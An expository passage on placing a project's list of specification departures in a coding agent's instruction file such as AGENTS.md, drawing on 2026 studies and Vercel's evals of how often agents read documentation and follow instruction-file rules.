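A coding agent may work on a project for many sessions, so the list of departures needs a permanent place. Many projects have an instruction file, AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent's software loads at the start of a session. An agent is less likely to read a list kept in another file. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) found that agents opened rule files other than AGENTS.md in only 3.5% of runs.

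The same applies to documentation. In *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, the company Vercel tested agents on new features of its web framework, Next.js 16. Agents passed every test when AGENTS.md contained a compressed 8-kilobyte index of the documentation. With "skills", packages of information that an agent opens when it decides it needs them, they passed at most 79%, even when explicitly told to use them. Without those instructions, agents with skills did no better than agents with no documentation. Vercel was testing its own product, but the result fits how rarely agents opened other rule files.

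New projects made with Next.js 16.2 therefore include an AGENTS.md file by default. Its notice from Next.js begins "This is NOT the Next.js you know", warns that interfaces, conventions and file structure may differ from the agent's training data, and directs the agent to the guides stored with the installed version. This is a very general form of step 2, since it announces a departure without describing it. When there are only a handful of departures, the file has room to list them all.

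Agents in ordinary use rarely consult reference documentation stored in a project. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) examined 557 real coding sessions with 3,033 uses of documentation files. Instruction files accounted for 35.4% of these uses, and descriptions of library interfaces for 1.3%. Agents ran a test within three actions of consulting documentation only 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% at other points, and Gao and Chen saw no agent explicitly check code against a document. Their data don't include websites or the model's unspoken reasoning, so agents may have consulted documentation and checked code against it more often than the records show.

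An instruction file works best for things the agent couldn't guess. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on real programming tasks. Files the agents wrote themselves raised costs by 20% to 23% without improving the success rate. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points, which could be due to chance. But the agents followed specific instructions. They used the Python tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that these files should be limited to special requirements, such as unusual coding practices, and a list of departures fits that recommendation.

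Putting an instruction in the file still doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared 621 instruction files with 6,541 commits that agents made in the same projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or never. The file doesn't show which instructions agents follow. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that the format has no built-in confirmation, so a missed rule can go unnoticed unless other tools check for it.

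About half of the repositories studied in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) have a rule about verifying work before calling it finished. This rule is only as useful as the tests the agent runs. An agent that runs the weaker median test suite will truthfully report that all tests pass, even if its code doesn't follow the specification.

Another common kind of instruction tells the agent to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the instruction file, which could undo the whole procedure. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the file asked for one convention and the code used another. They propose this kind of instruction as a fix for outdated files, and their version also tells the agent to report each inconsistency.

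Telling an agent to follow existing code when it conflicts with the specification file works if the file describes old code, but not if it sets out a new design. In a project whose old `median` still averages, for example, the agent would keep the average. The file's author can avoid this by marking the list of departures as requirements that take priority over existing code, while still asking the agent to report every inconsistency.
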